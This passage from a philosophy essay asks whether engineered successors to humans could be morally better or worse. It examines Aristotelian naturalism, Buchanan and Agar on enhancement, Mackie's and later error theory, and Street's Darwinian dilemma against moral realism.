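Skidelsky also claims that virtues correct common failings. Foot similarly argued in an early essay, *Virtues and Vices* (1978), that courage is a virtue only because fear so often tempts people to act badly. If a treatment removed that temptation, people would easily do what brave people now do with difficulty. On this account, they would not have become more courageous, because courage would have nothing left to correct.

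That may be right, but losing a virtue isn't always a misfortune. When vaccination ended smallpox, nurses no longer needed skill in treating it, and nobody was worse off for that. A critic who says the treatment for fear makes people worse would have to argue that the struggle against fear is valuable in itself. Foot's later defence of trustworthiness doesn't mention temptation. It rests on the human need to rely on one another's word, which would remain even if nobody were ever tempted to break it. The claim about virtues shows at most that "more virtuous" is a poor description of beings who behave well because they find it easy.

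The argument relies most heavily on a comparison with grammar, where an error that everyone makes stops being an error. English speakers once used "you" only for more than one person, so using it for a single friend was a mistake. Now everyone does it, and it is correct. Likewise, a trait that every member of a species has could not be a defect in that species. If everyone became kinder, the new level of kindness would be normal for the species, and today's level would be a defect only by a standard that does not exist yet.

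Thompson also compares forms of life with languages, but his account doesn't support this step. Unlike a new usage, which becomes correct when speakers adopt it, a defect remains a defect even if the whole species has it. Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, who follow Thompson in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, imagine a disease that leaves every living tiger with three legs. Each tiger would still be missing a leg. They also cite the birds of Chernobyl, whose brains are smaller than those of birds elsewhere. These birds would be stunted even if the radiation covered the whole earth.

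The comparison with grammar works better over long periods, though. Snakes descend from lizards that had legs, but nobody thinks a snake is defective for lacking them. Its body and its way of hunting have also changed, so it no longer needs legs. Groll and Lott accept that forms of life change in this way. A change that affects a whole species can therefore be either a shared defect or part of a new form of life, and Skidelsky's argument works only in the second case. Suppose a treatment made everyone somewhat more trustworthy but left them living in families and relying on promises. They would be better by the human standard, which would still apply to them.

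The argument works better for deeper changes, but then it rules out calling them worse as well as calling them better. If the descendants of the crowd of 2110 reorganised their lives around cruelty, they might eventually become healthy members of a cruel species, and on this view nobody could call the change a decline. Skidelsky also assumes Aristotelian naturalism and offers no argument to readers who reject it. Someone who thinks suffering is bad in any creature can say that a kinder species is better because it causes less suffering.

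### Buchanan's partly independent standard

In *Human nature and enhancement*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2008) responds to the worries that altering human nature is wrong in itself and that people who altered it would lose their ability to judge what is good. He argues that human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, and that people can judge it by a conception of the good they already have.

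In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan gives the example of a bias against strangers, which some evolutionary biologists consider part of human nature. If people could reduce this bias, there might be fewer wars, which would be a reason to reduce it even if it is natural. He compares human nature to a canvas. Painters have to work within the edges of the canvas they have, but this doesn't show that they should never change to another. In a review of the book, Jotterand (2011) explains that Buchanan's definition of enhancement leaves open whether the enhanced person is better off, since someone with a greatly improved memory might find it overwhelming.

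Buchanan concludes that our standard of goodness is "somewhat independent of our concept of human nature". Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, largely agrees but remarks that Buchanan doesn't say where this standard comes from or whether it has any objective authority. Blackford suggests that it may be part of human nature to develop standards by which humans find themselves unsatisfactory.

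If Blackford is right, Buchanan's reply only partly answers the problem of successors. Someone who condemns the bias against strangers may do so out of sympathy or a sense of fairness, which also belong to human psychology. In that case they are judging one part of human psychology by another, as Lewis's smoker does when he wishes the craving would go away. This shows that people can criticise human nature and try to improve it. It also supports the view, which Douglas (2015) finds persuasive in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, that offending against human nature is not a conclusive reason to oppose enhancement. But a successor might lack the sympathy as well as the bias. The standard used to condemn the bias would apply to that successor only if it were entirely independent of human psychology, which is a much stronger claim than that it is "somewhat independent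 of our concept of human nature".

### Human nature as a pattern and as a form

Groll and Lott think that "human nature" can mean two things and that Buchanan overlooks one of them. He uses the term for a statistical pattern of traits that most mature humans have, that education can't easily remove, and that help explain how people behave. They agree with him that this pattern includes both good and bad traits, so a trait's being part of it is no reason to keep or change that trait. The meaning they think he overlooks is the human form of life in Thompson's sense, which they call "human form". They argue that people do have some reason to preserve a trait if it belongs to human form.

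Groll and Lott also argue that nobody can apply Buchanan's definition without already having some idea of the form. The definition refers to *mature* humans, and to call an organism mature is to compare it with how its kind develops when nothing interrupts it. Maturity can't just be age, because a stunted organism can survive for a long time. It can't be what usually happens either, because most mayflies die before they mature. They then imagine a heart defect that affects 90% of adults and makes them nap at three every afternoon. Buchanan's definition would make it part of human nature, even though it would still be a defect.

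Groll and Lott treat the bias against strangers the same way. Calling it a bias implies that people are weighing something wrongly, so it can't belong to human form, however common it is. Hare's objection applies here too. We can recognise a defective heart because we know what hearts do, but to recognise distrust of strangers as a malfunction, rather than as one of the ways humans live, we need a view about how much strangers matter. Groll and Lott don't supply one. They compare human form with well-being, but we can't get advice from that concept either until someone says what well-being consists of.

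Even without those details, they think human form can support some enhancements. A tiger that could run at 150 miles per hour would benefit from its speed because it would help with hunting and eating, which belong to a tiger's life. Other tigers aren't defective for being slower, and the speed would not be good for the tiger if it disrupted its other activities. Sharper eyesight, or even the ability to fly, might be good for humans for the same reason.

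People could also remove weaknesses that serve no purpose. A deer needs flexible skin to move quickly, but it gains nothing from having skin that is easy to pierce, so it would be better off if its skin were both flexible and tough. Grief is a harder case. Love requires an openness that exposes people to loss, so a treatment that made them immune to heartbreak might damage their capacity for love.

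Groll and Lott argue that a change can't be good for a creature if it would create a new form. A tiger with the abilities and way of life that philosophy requires would no longer be a tiger, but what they call a "phiger". Philosophy is useless to tigers, and although it is good for phigers, becoming a phiger would not make a tiger better off. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, makes the same point about elk. Bull elk injure one another in fights over females, but a creature that could settle these disputes by debating and voting would not be an elk. For the same reason, Groll and Lott think it is unintelligible to defend a radical enhancement of humans by saying that it would be good for us.

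This conclusion depends on their claim that an individual can't survive a radical change of form. They admit that they may have no general account of how much change an individual can survive. A woman who woke from a treatment with the same memories and friends but entirely new emotions would surely think that something had happened to *her*. If she is right, it makes sense to ask whether the change was good for her.

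The answer also depends on how broadly one describes human form. *Philosophical Anthropology, Ethics, and Human Enhancement*, which draws on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, lists features such as self-awareness, thought, free choice, the desire for pleasure and the need for a healthy body. Successors could have all of these and still differ greatly from us in what they love and fear. If human form consists only of these features, even a large change in psychology might be an improvement within the same kind.

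Gradual change raises another problem. Groll and Lott compare human form to the ship of Theseus, which its owners could rebuild completely by replacing one plank at a time. Suppose that each of a hundred generations makes a small change that is an improvement by the standard of the form it inherited. The first and last generations may still have no form in common, and then this view provides no standard by which the last is better than the first. A series of improvements could therefore produce a new kind that is not an improvement on the old one.

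Lott's example of elk also shows that goodness within a kind may have little to do with morality. A bull that fights well is a good elk, and his fighting stops other bulls from breeding. Lott accepts that members of some species may live well by preventing others of their kind from doing so. He is confident that humans are different, but he says Foot's framework alone doesn't guarantee it. Under that framework, if successors lived as elk do, the winners would be excellent successors, and a human appalled by their lives would be making the jellyfish expert's mistake.

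### Agar's case for moderate enhancement

Nicholas Agar also opposes radical enhancement, but he argues from what members of a species value rather than from what makes them good specimens. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he defends moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what humans can already reach, and rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond. Genetic changes that let someone run like today's elite athletes would be moderate, while extending life far past the 122 years that the Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment lived would be radical.

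Agar's species relativism is the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another. Radically enhanced people might therefore properly value lives that have little to offer humans. Agar thinks that humans deciding whether to become such people should judge by human values, a policy he calls the anthropocentric ideal. He contrasts this with an objective ideal of judging an enhancement by how much it increases a capacity. By that measure, a longer life is always a greater enhancement, whatever its other effects on the people who live it.

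He admits that humans want longer lives and greater abilities, but he objects that radical enhancement would probably promote these values at the expense of others. For example, he predicts that people who no longer aged would live restricted lives because they would be so afraid of death. They might also lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love. These would be losses by human standards even if the people who suffered them were later glad they had changed.

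Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to support this case. He grants that people everywhere have cared about the security of their societies and loved their children. But beyond some such minimum, their values differ, and some of the clashes within modern societies look permanent. He suggests that Agar appeal to values he shares with his readers instead of values shared by the whole species.

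Blackford also argues that human values may favour going beyond human limits. When the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that a life without death would not be a human life, Niko Kolodny asked why people shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Blackford thinks it may be natural for people in many societies to chafe at this.

The second objection is more serious. Agar could accept that values vary and still expect nearly everyone to agree that a life ruled by fear is bad. But if humans also want to exceed their limits, species relativism alone gives them no reason to stop near the present ones. Agar has to show, for each enhancement, that what people would lose matters more to them than what they would gain. The results might differ for memory, eyesight and length of life. Blackford considers the prediction about fear of death speculative. He favours proceeding through moderate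 enhancements and reassessing at each stage, since he thinks people can only choose by their present values.

Blackford also questions the biology. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he thinks radical enhancement may well create a barrier to breeding. Blackford replies that ageless people might mostly marry each other, as wealthy people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate breeding population. Agar's main worries don't require a new species. A crippling fear of death, for example, would be just as bad if the people who had it still had children with everyone else.

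### Aliens whose young are harmed by kindness

A new nature might change moral principles themselves or only how they apply, a distinction Cobbe draws. The aliens in *Genetic Modification and Human Ontology*, whose young can't bear kindness, seem to differ from humans only in how the principles apply. The reader who recognised the aliens' motive had a hunch that any such example would turn out to be moral in ways humans recognise, and added that human parents also disagree about how much to let children work out for themselves.

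We can test the hunch by changing the facts. Suppose a doctor invents a pill that stops affection from harming the young aliens. If their parents then see nothing wrong with cuddling them, the parents were only trying to avoid harm, and they share that value with us. If they still think it wicked to cuddle a child, they have come to value coldness for its own sake. The example as described fits the first result better, because the aliens condemn affection for stopping their children from becoming what they could be.

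Foot and Thompson could say in either case that a cold parent is a good alien and a bad human. They could even apply one principle to both species, that parents should help their young live the life of their kind. But this principle has almost no content until someone describes that life. In a species whose adults lived by cruelty, parents would satisfy it by teaching cruelty. So humans and aliens could agree on the principle and still have no shared standard for comparing the lives they prepare their children for.

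Other readers of the post suggested cases that are harder to explain as the same values applied to different circumstances. One imagined changing the human genome so that people enjoyed killing each other, accepted it morally and died without pain or panic. The reader said this would be fine because everyone would agree to it. Killing would no longer hurt, which is a change in circumstances, but the victims would still lose the rest of their lives. Anyone who thinks that loss is a harm will conclude that the new humans have given up a basic value rather than applied it in a new way. Another reader recommended *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by Yudkowsky about aliens who eat most of their own children and regard this as the essence of goodness.

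The successors who object to favouring one's own children could be like either sort of alien. If they raise all children in common because children do better that way, they have found a better way to do something humans already care about, and humans could call this an improvement by the standards of their own form of life. If they would refuse to favour their own children even when this left every child worse off, the disagreement is basic, and a philosopher who ties goodness to kinds can say only that such favouritism may be good in humans and bad in successors.

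## If no moral claim is true, can one set of values still be better than another?

Error theorists think that favouring one's own children is neither good in humans nor bad in successors, because people who make moral claims are trying to state facts that do not exist. In the encyclopedia entry *Error theory*, the philosopher Richard Joyce compares this view to atheism. Atheists think that believers are making real assertions about God, not merely expressing feelings, but that nothing makes those assertions true.

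### Mackie's two arguments

The name comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), whose first chapter opens with the claim that there are no objective values. Mackie thought that ordinary moral language includes a claim to objectivity. "Go to bed now" is usually advice that applies only if the listener wants a good night's sleep, but "Don't murder children" is meant to apply even to someone who enjoys murdering them. Philosophers call the first a hypothetical imperative and the second a categorical one. Mackie rejected the idea that some categorical imperatives hold objectively, whatever people want and whatever customs they follow.

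Mackie's argument from disagreement starts from the great variety of moral codes. Some societies approve of monogamy and others do not. Mackie thought it much more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live that way than that monogamous societies have better access to the moral facts about marriage. As Joyce explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, critics answer either that people agree about basic principles more than they seem to, as Cobbe believed, or that the disagreement has a better explanation than Mackie's. Successors who rejected every human value would add to the variety of moral codes, but they wouldn't strengthen the argument much, because a realist could suppose that their psychology, or ours, hides the moral facts.

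In the book, Mackie relied more on the argument from queerness. Objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", he wrote, and people would need a special faculty to detect them. His model was Plato's Form of the Good, which makes anyone who knows it pursue it. He also mentioned Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that a situation could itself demand a certain action. The lecture handout *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) compares the argument with the case against phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Applied to moral values, it runs:

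1. If moral values existed, they would be objectively prescriptive, meaning that they would direct people to act whatever those people wanted.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So moral values do not exist.

Robust realists reject line 2. Others reject line 1 because they think that moral language works without any such assumption.

Mackie may not have accepted line 1 in this form. He allowed that a stranger's agony gives people a reason to help if they are speaking from within an institution, by which he meant a practice with rules, such as chess or promising. Chess players have to move bishops diagonally, but nobody has to play chess. In *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Berker (2019) counts 46 places where Mackie says there are no *objective* values and none where he says there are no moral values. On Berker's reading, Mackie thought that moral values exist but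 depend on human concerns. If so, he belongs with the philosophers who base value on our responses, and he could truthfully say that a successor is better or worse in relation to those concerns. Berker admits that a few passages fit his reading badly. Joyce and Jonas Olson, however, clearly hold that no moral claim is true.

### Reasons that bind people whatever they want

Joyce argues in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) that a moral requirement is supposed to give everyone a reason to comply. He contrasts this with the rules of the arena for Celadus, a man forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules forbid Celadus to throw sand in his opponent's eyes, and they apply to him whether he likes them or not. But if throwing sand would save his life, the rules give him no reason to hold back. Joyce thinks moral rules are supposed to have more authority over us than the arena's rules have over Celadus,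 but that they lack this extra authority.

Joyce's account of reasons resembles Smith's, which depends on what people would want after deliberating well. Smith hoped that everyone who deliberated well would end up wanting the same things, but Joyce thinks they wouldn't. His doubt is easy to share in the case of a successor, because good deliberation has to start from some desires, and a successor may start from very different ones than humans do.

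In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Olson objects that moral claims imply an irreducibly normative relation, which he finds too strange to believe in. They imply that some facts count in favour of an action for everyone, and that this relation does not reduce to facts about rules or desires. A chess player's reason to move a bishop diagonally, by contrast, consists of facts about the rules and about wanting to play.

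Olson also separates this argument from other queerness arguments. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Error Theory*, one of these concerns the link between moral and natural properties. If utilitarianism is true, every act that maximises happiness must be right, and it can seem odd that two distinct properties should always go together. This argument relies on the principle Vallentyne used against fixed accounts, that properties which necessarily go together are one property. Olson considers the principle too controversial to support error theory. His own argument is stronger because it doesn't rely on that principle, but it still depends on the reader finding irreducible reasons incredible. A realist can reply that they are unlike anything else because nothing else is a reason.

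### What follows for successors

Suppose an advocate of enhancement says that successors would be morally better than humans, and a critic says that they would be morally worse and that we ought to stay as we are. If error theory is correct, all three claims are untrue, because each relies on a moral standard with authority over people who do not care about it, and no such standard exists.

If no moral claim is true, the advocate can't infer that redesigning people is permissible from the fact that it isn't wrong. Permissibility is another moral notion, as *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* points out, so error theorists don't think that everything is permitted. The critic also can't conclude that nobody should create successors just because they would be no better than humans. This "should" is either moral, in which case the conclusion isn't true either, or rests on something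 people want.

Blackford's *The Mystery of Moral Authority* (2016) treats morality as a human institution and is sceptical of its claim to objective authority. In his later essay on enhancement, he applies this scepticism to both sides of the debate. His main example of an ambitious advocate is Ted Chu, who thinks that humanity's purpose is to create non-biological "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward, and that human happiness matters only if it serves some such purpose. Blackford asks where an obligation to create them could come from, since human laws and moral systems do not contain one and few people want to do it. He concludes that nobody who is unmoved by Chu's vision is obliged to adopt it, and that neither rationality nor morality requires us to "remain human". He still recommends caution, but he bases it on something he is confident that people value, the social bonds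 that depend on empathy.

Error theory gives little support to critics who call the advocate's claim *incoherent*. Error theorists understand "the successor is morally better" well enough to deny it, just as we can understand and deny the claim that a house is haunted. Their argument doesn't depend on the successor having a different psychology. If they are right, it is also untrue that a world without smallpox is morally better than a world with it, and untrue that the drug that made everyone enjoy cruelty made the world morally worse. Many philosophers consider such consequences good grounds for rejecting the theory.

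### Does "not better and not worse" mean "equal"?

Error theorists who say that successors are neither better nor worse than humans must also deny that the two are equally good. Equality may seem to follow, but "equally good" is a moral claim as well. If the two were exactly equal, a small advantage would make one of them better, so curing one more headache among the successors would make theirs the better world, which error theorists also deny.

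*Why formal objections to the error theory fail* (Streumer and Wodak, 2021) answers a similar puzzle about permission. Critics argue that if "lying is impermissible" is false, then lying is not impermissible, so it must be permissible. But error theorists say that "lying is permissible" is false too. Streumer and Wodak compare this with the belief, once common in some communities, that objects can be spiritually pure or impure. Most of us would say that a house isn't spiritually impure, but we wouldn't conclude that it is spiritually pure, because we don't believe in spiritual purity. Only a believer assumes that every house must be one or the other. Similarly, the number 157 isn't permissible, but nobody thinks it is impermissible.

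The same reasoning applies to "better". Things are better, worse or equal only by some standard. If there is no moral standard, humans and successors don't tie by it, just as two people don't tie in a race that nobody held. Listeners who hear "not better and not worse" naturally infer a tie because they assume there is a standard, and an error theorist can correct them by adding "and not equal either".

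Christine Tiefensee raised a related problem about words like "ought" and "may". Linguists often explain these words by ranking possible worlds by a standard, such as the law or morality. She argued that no ranking can represent error theory, because a ranking that puts all worlds level makes everything permissible, and any other ranking makes something wrong. *Formulating moral error theory* replies that error theorists don't need a special ranking. They can accept many rankings and deny that any of them is the objective moral standard. If John never danced, "John stopped dancing" and "John didn't stop dancing" both falsely assume that he used to dance. On this version of error theory, "the successor is morally better" and "the successor is not morally better" similarly both falsely assume that there is an objective moral standard.

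The two replies therefore disagree about the sentence "the successor is not morally better". Streumer and Wodak count it as true, whereas *Formulating moral error theory* treats what people ordinarily convey by it as false. Neither reply implies that the successor and the human are equal. In the wider dispute, which has continued, Tiefensee and Wheeler insist that error theorists must answer formal objections directly. Streumer and Wodak (2023) replied in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?* that the principles behind those objections are much more contentious than people assume.

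### Sheepdogs, friendships and suffering

Mackie accepted that many evaluations are true. Judges at a sheepdog trial apply agreed standards, and it can be a fact that one dog did better than another by those standards. Someone who wants a quiet dog to sit by the fire can accept the result and still choose the dog that came last.

People can judge successors in the same way once they have stated a standard. Suppose that the average human suffers severely on 30 days a year and has six friendships that last for decades, while the average successor has two such days and one such friendship. The successor scores higher if the standard is less suffering, and the human scores higher if it is more lasting friendships. Both results are true, and humans and successors could agree on both.

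Someone who wants an overall score could count each friendship as worth *w* days of suffering. The human then scores 6*w* − 30 and the successor *w* − 2. If a friendship is worth five days of suffering, the human scores 0 and the successor 3. If it is worth ten, the human scores 30 and the successor 8. The scores are equal when *w* is 5.6. A realist can say that some choices of *w* are mistaken, but an error theorist thinks no moral fact makes any choice correct.

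A purpose can make one standard more useful than another. Shepherds need dogs that can gather a flock, so they have no use for a contest that rewards fluffy tails. Shepherds broadly agree about what they want from their dogs, but humans and successors may share no purpose that would help them choose *w*.

Claims about means and ends can also be true. If a woman wants to suffer less and a treatment would reduce her suffering, the treatment would get her something she wants. Error theorists can appeal only to present wants like hers when they answer Foht's question about choosing new kinds of goodness.

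People can also just prefer one future to another. A man who hates the idea of a world with so few friendships can campaign against it without claiming that moral facts support him. The philosopher R. M. Hare doubted that objective values would add anything to such concerns. He imagined one world with values built into its fabric and another from which those values have vanished, while the people in both go on caring about the same things. He thought there was no difference between the two worlds.

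Mackie replied that the two worlds differ when people acquire new concerns. In the first world, they could do this by discovering that something was worth caring about. In the second, they would have to develop a new feeling. Successors have many new concerns, so this difference matters for them. Successors who object to favouring one's own children may have learned things about the lives of strangers' children that would move humans too. But if Mackie is right, they haven't discovered that favouritism is wrong, because there was no such fact to discover. He adds that agreement about values doesn't make them objective, so even if every human came to share the successors' view, that would show only that they all now felt the same way.

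### What "improvement" would mean after error theory

People who accept error theory have to decide what to do with moral language, which the thesis *Ethics Without Errors* calls the "Now What" problem. Abolitionists want to give up moral language. One of them, Ian Hinckfuss, argued in 1987 that moral thinking makes societies more authoritarian and conflicts harder to settle. Abolitionists could still call successors an improvement by the standard of suffering, or say that they themselves would prefer a world of successors, but they would stop using "improvement" to mean anything more. Discussion would be more long-winded, but people would have to reveal what value of *w* they were using.

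Joyce prefers to keep morality as a fiction. He thinks moral thoughts help people resist temptation, and can do so even if people admit on reflection that the thoughts aren't true. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, distinguishes two forms of this proposal. In one, moral judgements become beliefs about what is true in a story, so "the successor is an improvement" could be true in the way it is true that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. In the other, people make believe that the successor is an improvement.

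Either way, someone has to choose the story, and a story that helps humans resist human temptations might be useless to successors. It may also be hard to make large sacrifices for a fictional improvement. Ridge cites Mackie's remark that nobody could consistently "make a big thing" of praising a god they believed existed only in people's minds, and suspects Mackie would have thought the same about moral values.

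Olson recommends that people go on believing moral claims, accepting error theory when they do philosophy and forgetting about it the rest of the time. "The successor is an improvement" would then have its ordinary meaning, and some people would sincerely believe it, but it would be false. The proposal suits familiar situations, where people have settled moral habits, better than it suits successors, because hardly anyone has habits for judging them. People also mostly think about successors when they are in a reflective mood, which is when they are most likely to remember that they don't believe in moral facts.

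Reformers would give moral words a meaning that involves no error. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, attributes such a proposal to Mackie. Ridge thinks Mackie wanted only to prune the language, because moral words already have some harmless uses. Ridge compares them to the word "lucky". Some people who call a gambler lucky mean that he has a lasting quality that makes him likely to win again, which nobody has. Others mean that he has done better than anyone could have expected, which is true of many gamblers. We can drop the first use and keep the second.

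After such a reform, "improvement" might mean "better by the standards we have adopted", and the claim that successors are an improvement could be true. Mackie wrote that morality is "not to be discovered but to be made", and that people may need to remake part of it. He thought keeping promises was worth preserving as a virtue but patriotism might have outlived its usefulness. But successors could adopt different standards, and then "We improved" and "You got worse" could both be true, as on Boyd's theory.

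Error theorists cannot say that people have a moral duty to choose one of these proposals. Ridge points out the problem this creates for Mackie, who needs reasons for remaking morality that are less arbitrary than a tyrant's wishes or a code among thieves. The obvious candidates are reasons based on what people want, but error theorists can appeal to these only if their theory does not rule them out too.

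### Whether the argument spreads to reasons for belief

If engineers find deep cracks in a bridge, a driver who hears about it has a reason to believe that the bridge is unsafe, even if she would much rather not believe it. This looks like a reason that binds her whatever she wants, which is exactly what error theorists find incredible. Terence Cuneo turned the similarity into an argument for moral facts in *The Normative Web* (2007). Its core is:

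1. If there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what people have reason to believe.
2. There are facts about what people have reason to believe.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo also argued that error theorists who deny line 2 contradict themselves if they offer reasons for believing their theory. If they offer none, he argued, nobody has any reason to agree with them.

One reply is that reasons for belief depend on a standard, as marks in a sheepdog trial do. The driver who ignores the cracks falls short by the standard of believing what is true. This weakens line 1, but it makes the standard for belief optional, and most people think the driver would be making a mistake even if she had no interest in the truth. Olson answers the charge of self-contradiction by arguing that an argument can be sound without giving anyone an irreducible reason to accept it. Euclid's proof, for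 example, would still show that there is no largest prime number. I think this answers the charge, but it doesn't remove the feeling that the driver has a reason.

 

Streumer accepts that the argument extends beyond morality, and his error theory covers all normative judgements, including those about reasons for belief. He argues that nobody can believe this theory. People who understood it would see that it leaves them with no reason to believe it, and he thinks nobody can hold a belief while thinking there is no reason for it. He counts this in the theory's favour, because it would explain why the theory seems so implausible even if it is true. *Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* argues that this defence does not rescue the theory from its implausible moral consequences, even if Streumer is right that we cannot believe it.

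If Streumer's wider theory is right, fewer claims about successors can be true. The woman who wants to suffer less would have no reason to take the treatment, though it would still reduce her suffering. Successors would not form their beliefs more reasonably than humans do, but they might still reach true conclusions more often. The scores for suffering and friendship would not change, because they only measure how well humans and successors meet a stated rule.

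Whether successors could believe the theory depends on why humans can't. If the obstacle is peculiar to human minds, a successor might not face it, and might believe a truth that no human could. But if believing something requires thinking there is some reason to believe it, a successor would face the same obstacle.

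## Is there a standard of value that depends on no particular psychology?

If robust realists are right, there is a fact about whether a successor is better than humans, and no change of psychology can alter it. But robust realism leaves open what the true standard is. One realist may think that only happiness matters, and another that justice matters more, so anyone who wants to rank a successor also needs a particular standard.

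### Facts that nobody's attitudes make true

Derek Parfit defended robust realism with the example of a man who plans for his future as other people do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes. If people's reasons depend only on what they want now, he has no reason to choose the slight pain. Parfit thought the man obviously does have a reason, and concluded that some reasons don't come from anyone's desires.

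Anyone who replies that the man will want to avoid the agony once Tuesday arrives is already assuming a principle of prudence, on which his future desires count now whatever he currently wants. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make this point in a passage that Schultz quotes in a review of their 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*.

David Enoch bases his argument for an independent standard on deliberation. A woman who wonders whether to leave her job is trying to find out what she has most reason to do, and she can't take the question seriously if she thinks that whatever she chooses will be correct because she chose it. Enoch thinks people may believe in normative facts because deliberation requires them, just as physicists believe in electrons because their explanations require them. His opponents reply that the woman only has to assume that one answer is better *given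 what she cares about*. If they are right, a successor who cared about other things could deliberate just as seriously and reach a different answer without being mistaken.

### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street thinks that value depends on the attitudes of the creatures that value things. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot explain how evolved creatures came to know independent moral truths:

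1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has one.
3. If it has none, most human value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If it has one, our ancestors must have survived better because they grasped those truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism has no acceptable account of the relation.

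To support line 1, Street notes that most people think they owe more help to their own children than to strangers. The reverse judgement is just as possible, but hardly anyone makes it, and parents who did would have left fewer descendants. She claims that selection acted on tendencies older than judgements in words, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that these tendencies later influenced what people said and thought. If humans had evolved more as lions did, males would often have felt that circumstances called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not have held it against them.

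To explain line 3, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda by boat but lets the wind and tide carry them. They might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may answer that people can steer, because they reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that people can test a value only by relying on other values, so if selection distorted all the values they started with, it also distorted the ones they use to make corrections.

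Most realists would rather say that natural selection's influence on our values is related to independent truths about value. Parfit suggested to Street that natural selection may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for their speed. She treats this as a scientific hypothesis and offers a rival. On her account, people who felt that a favour called for a favour in return tended to return favours, which helped them survive and reproduce. A Venus flytrap similarly benefits from snapping shut on an insect, without needing to grasp any truth about what it ought to do. Street considers her hypothesis better science because it explains the same judgements without independent truths about value.

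The ability to grasp moral truths might instead be a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics presumably is. Street asks how that other ability is related to the moral truths. If they are unrelated, a highly specialised capacity arose by accident, which she finds about as believable as an eye arising that way. If they are related, the realist has to explain how, and faces the original dilemma again.

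### A realist reply, and two species

In his reply, Enoch accepts that moral truths did not cause our moral beliefs. But if survival is usually good, he argues, many of our ancestors' values would still have been roughly right, because natural selection made them value things that helped them survive. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. Either way, he concludes, the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge.

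Street objects that replies of this kind assume the sort of judgement under suspicion. We believe that survival is good, but natural selection would have made us believe that whether or not it was true. Realists can answer that nobody can check a basic source of belief without relying on it, just as nobody can test eyesight in general without looking at something. This is a fair answer to a sceptic who doubts everything, but it helps less when two kinds of creature start from different values.

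Suppose humans meet an intelligent species descended from lions. Its males think they ought to kill a rival's infants when they take over a family, and on reflection the mothers agree. A human philosopher argues that it is good to protect the helpless, that selection made humans care for their helpless young, and that human values are therefore roughly right. A lion philosopher argues that it is good for the strongest families to continue, that selection made lions act accordingly, and that lion values are therefore roughly right. If robust realism is true, at most one of them is right about killing infants. But their arguments have the same form, both species have survived, and both sets of values may be coherent. Learning more biology would only help each side explain more precisely why it believes what it does.

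Agreement between creatures with different psychologies could be evidence for a standard that depends on none of them. If the lions came to reject the killing after learning more and reasoning carefully, and creatures with quite different histories did too, their ancestry would not easily explain the agreement. A realist could take this as a sign that they had all noticed the same fact. If they never agreed, the human realist could still say that the lions are wrong and that the infants die for nothing, but the lions would deny that the deaths serve no purpose.

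An engineered successor would not have this kind of evolutionary history, but its values would still have causes. Street says her problem arises for any extensive influence on values that scientists can explain without mentioning moral truths, not just evolution. If the engineers gave the successor values they liked, its agreement with them would not be evidence that they were right.

If robust realism is true, a successor could be better than humans even if no human could ever recognise that it was. But humans may then have no way to tell a successor who has discovered a moral truth from one who has made a new mistake.

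### The point of view of the universe

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that at least one moral principle survives Street's attack. They take it from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's from "the point of view of the universe". They combine this principle of benevolence with hedonism, the view that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves. The resulting standard applies to any being that can feel.

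Schultz reports three requirements that de Lazari-Radek and Singer set for the most reliable moral intuitions. Careful reflection should make the intuition seem self-evident, other careful thinkers should reach it independently, and there should be no plausible explanation of it as the product of a process that doesn't track the truth. The belief that parents owe more to their own children fails the last test, because natural selection explains it so well. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think benevolence passes, because caring equally about strangers would not have helped anyone's genes. Reason helped our ancestors survive, and once they could reason they could discover truths with no survival value, as mathematicians do. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012), they use this argument to answer Street and to favour impartiality over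 egoism.

By this standard, the successors who think it wrong to favour one's own children are right and most humans are wrong, unless such favouritism makes everyone happier overall. The successors have understood something that natural selection made hard for humans to accept.

Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that the principle is so secure. Sidgwick said it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children, but Crisp suspects the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality. He also argues that egoism passes the evolutionary test at least as well as the principle does, because selection favours concern for oneself and one's kin, which is neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer find support for benevolence in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism,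 Buddhism and Hinduism, but Crisp thinks these traditions' teachings are mostly very distant from the utilitarian principle.

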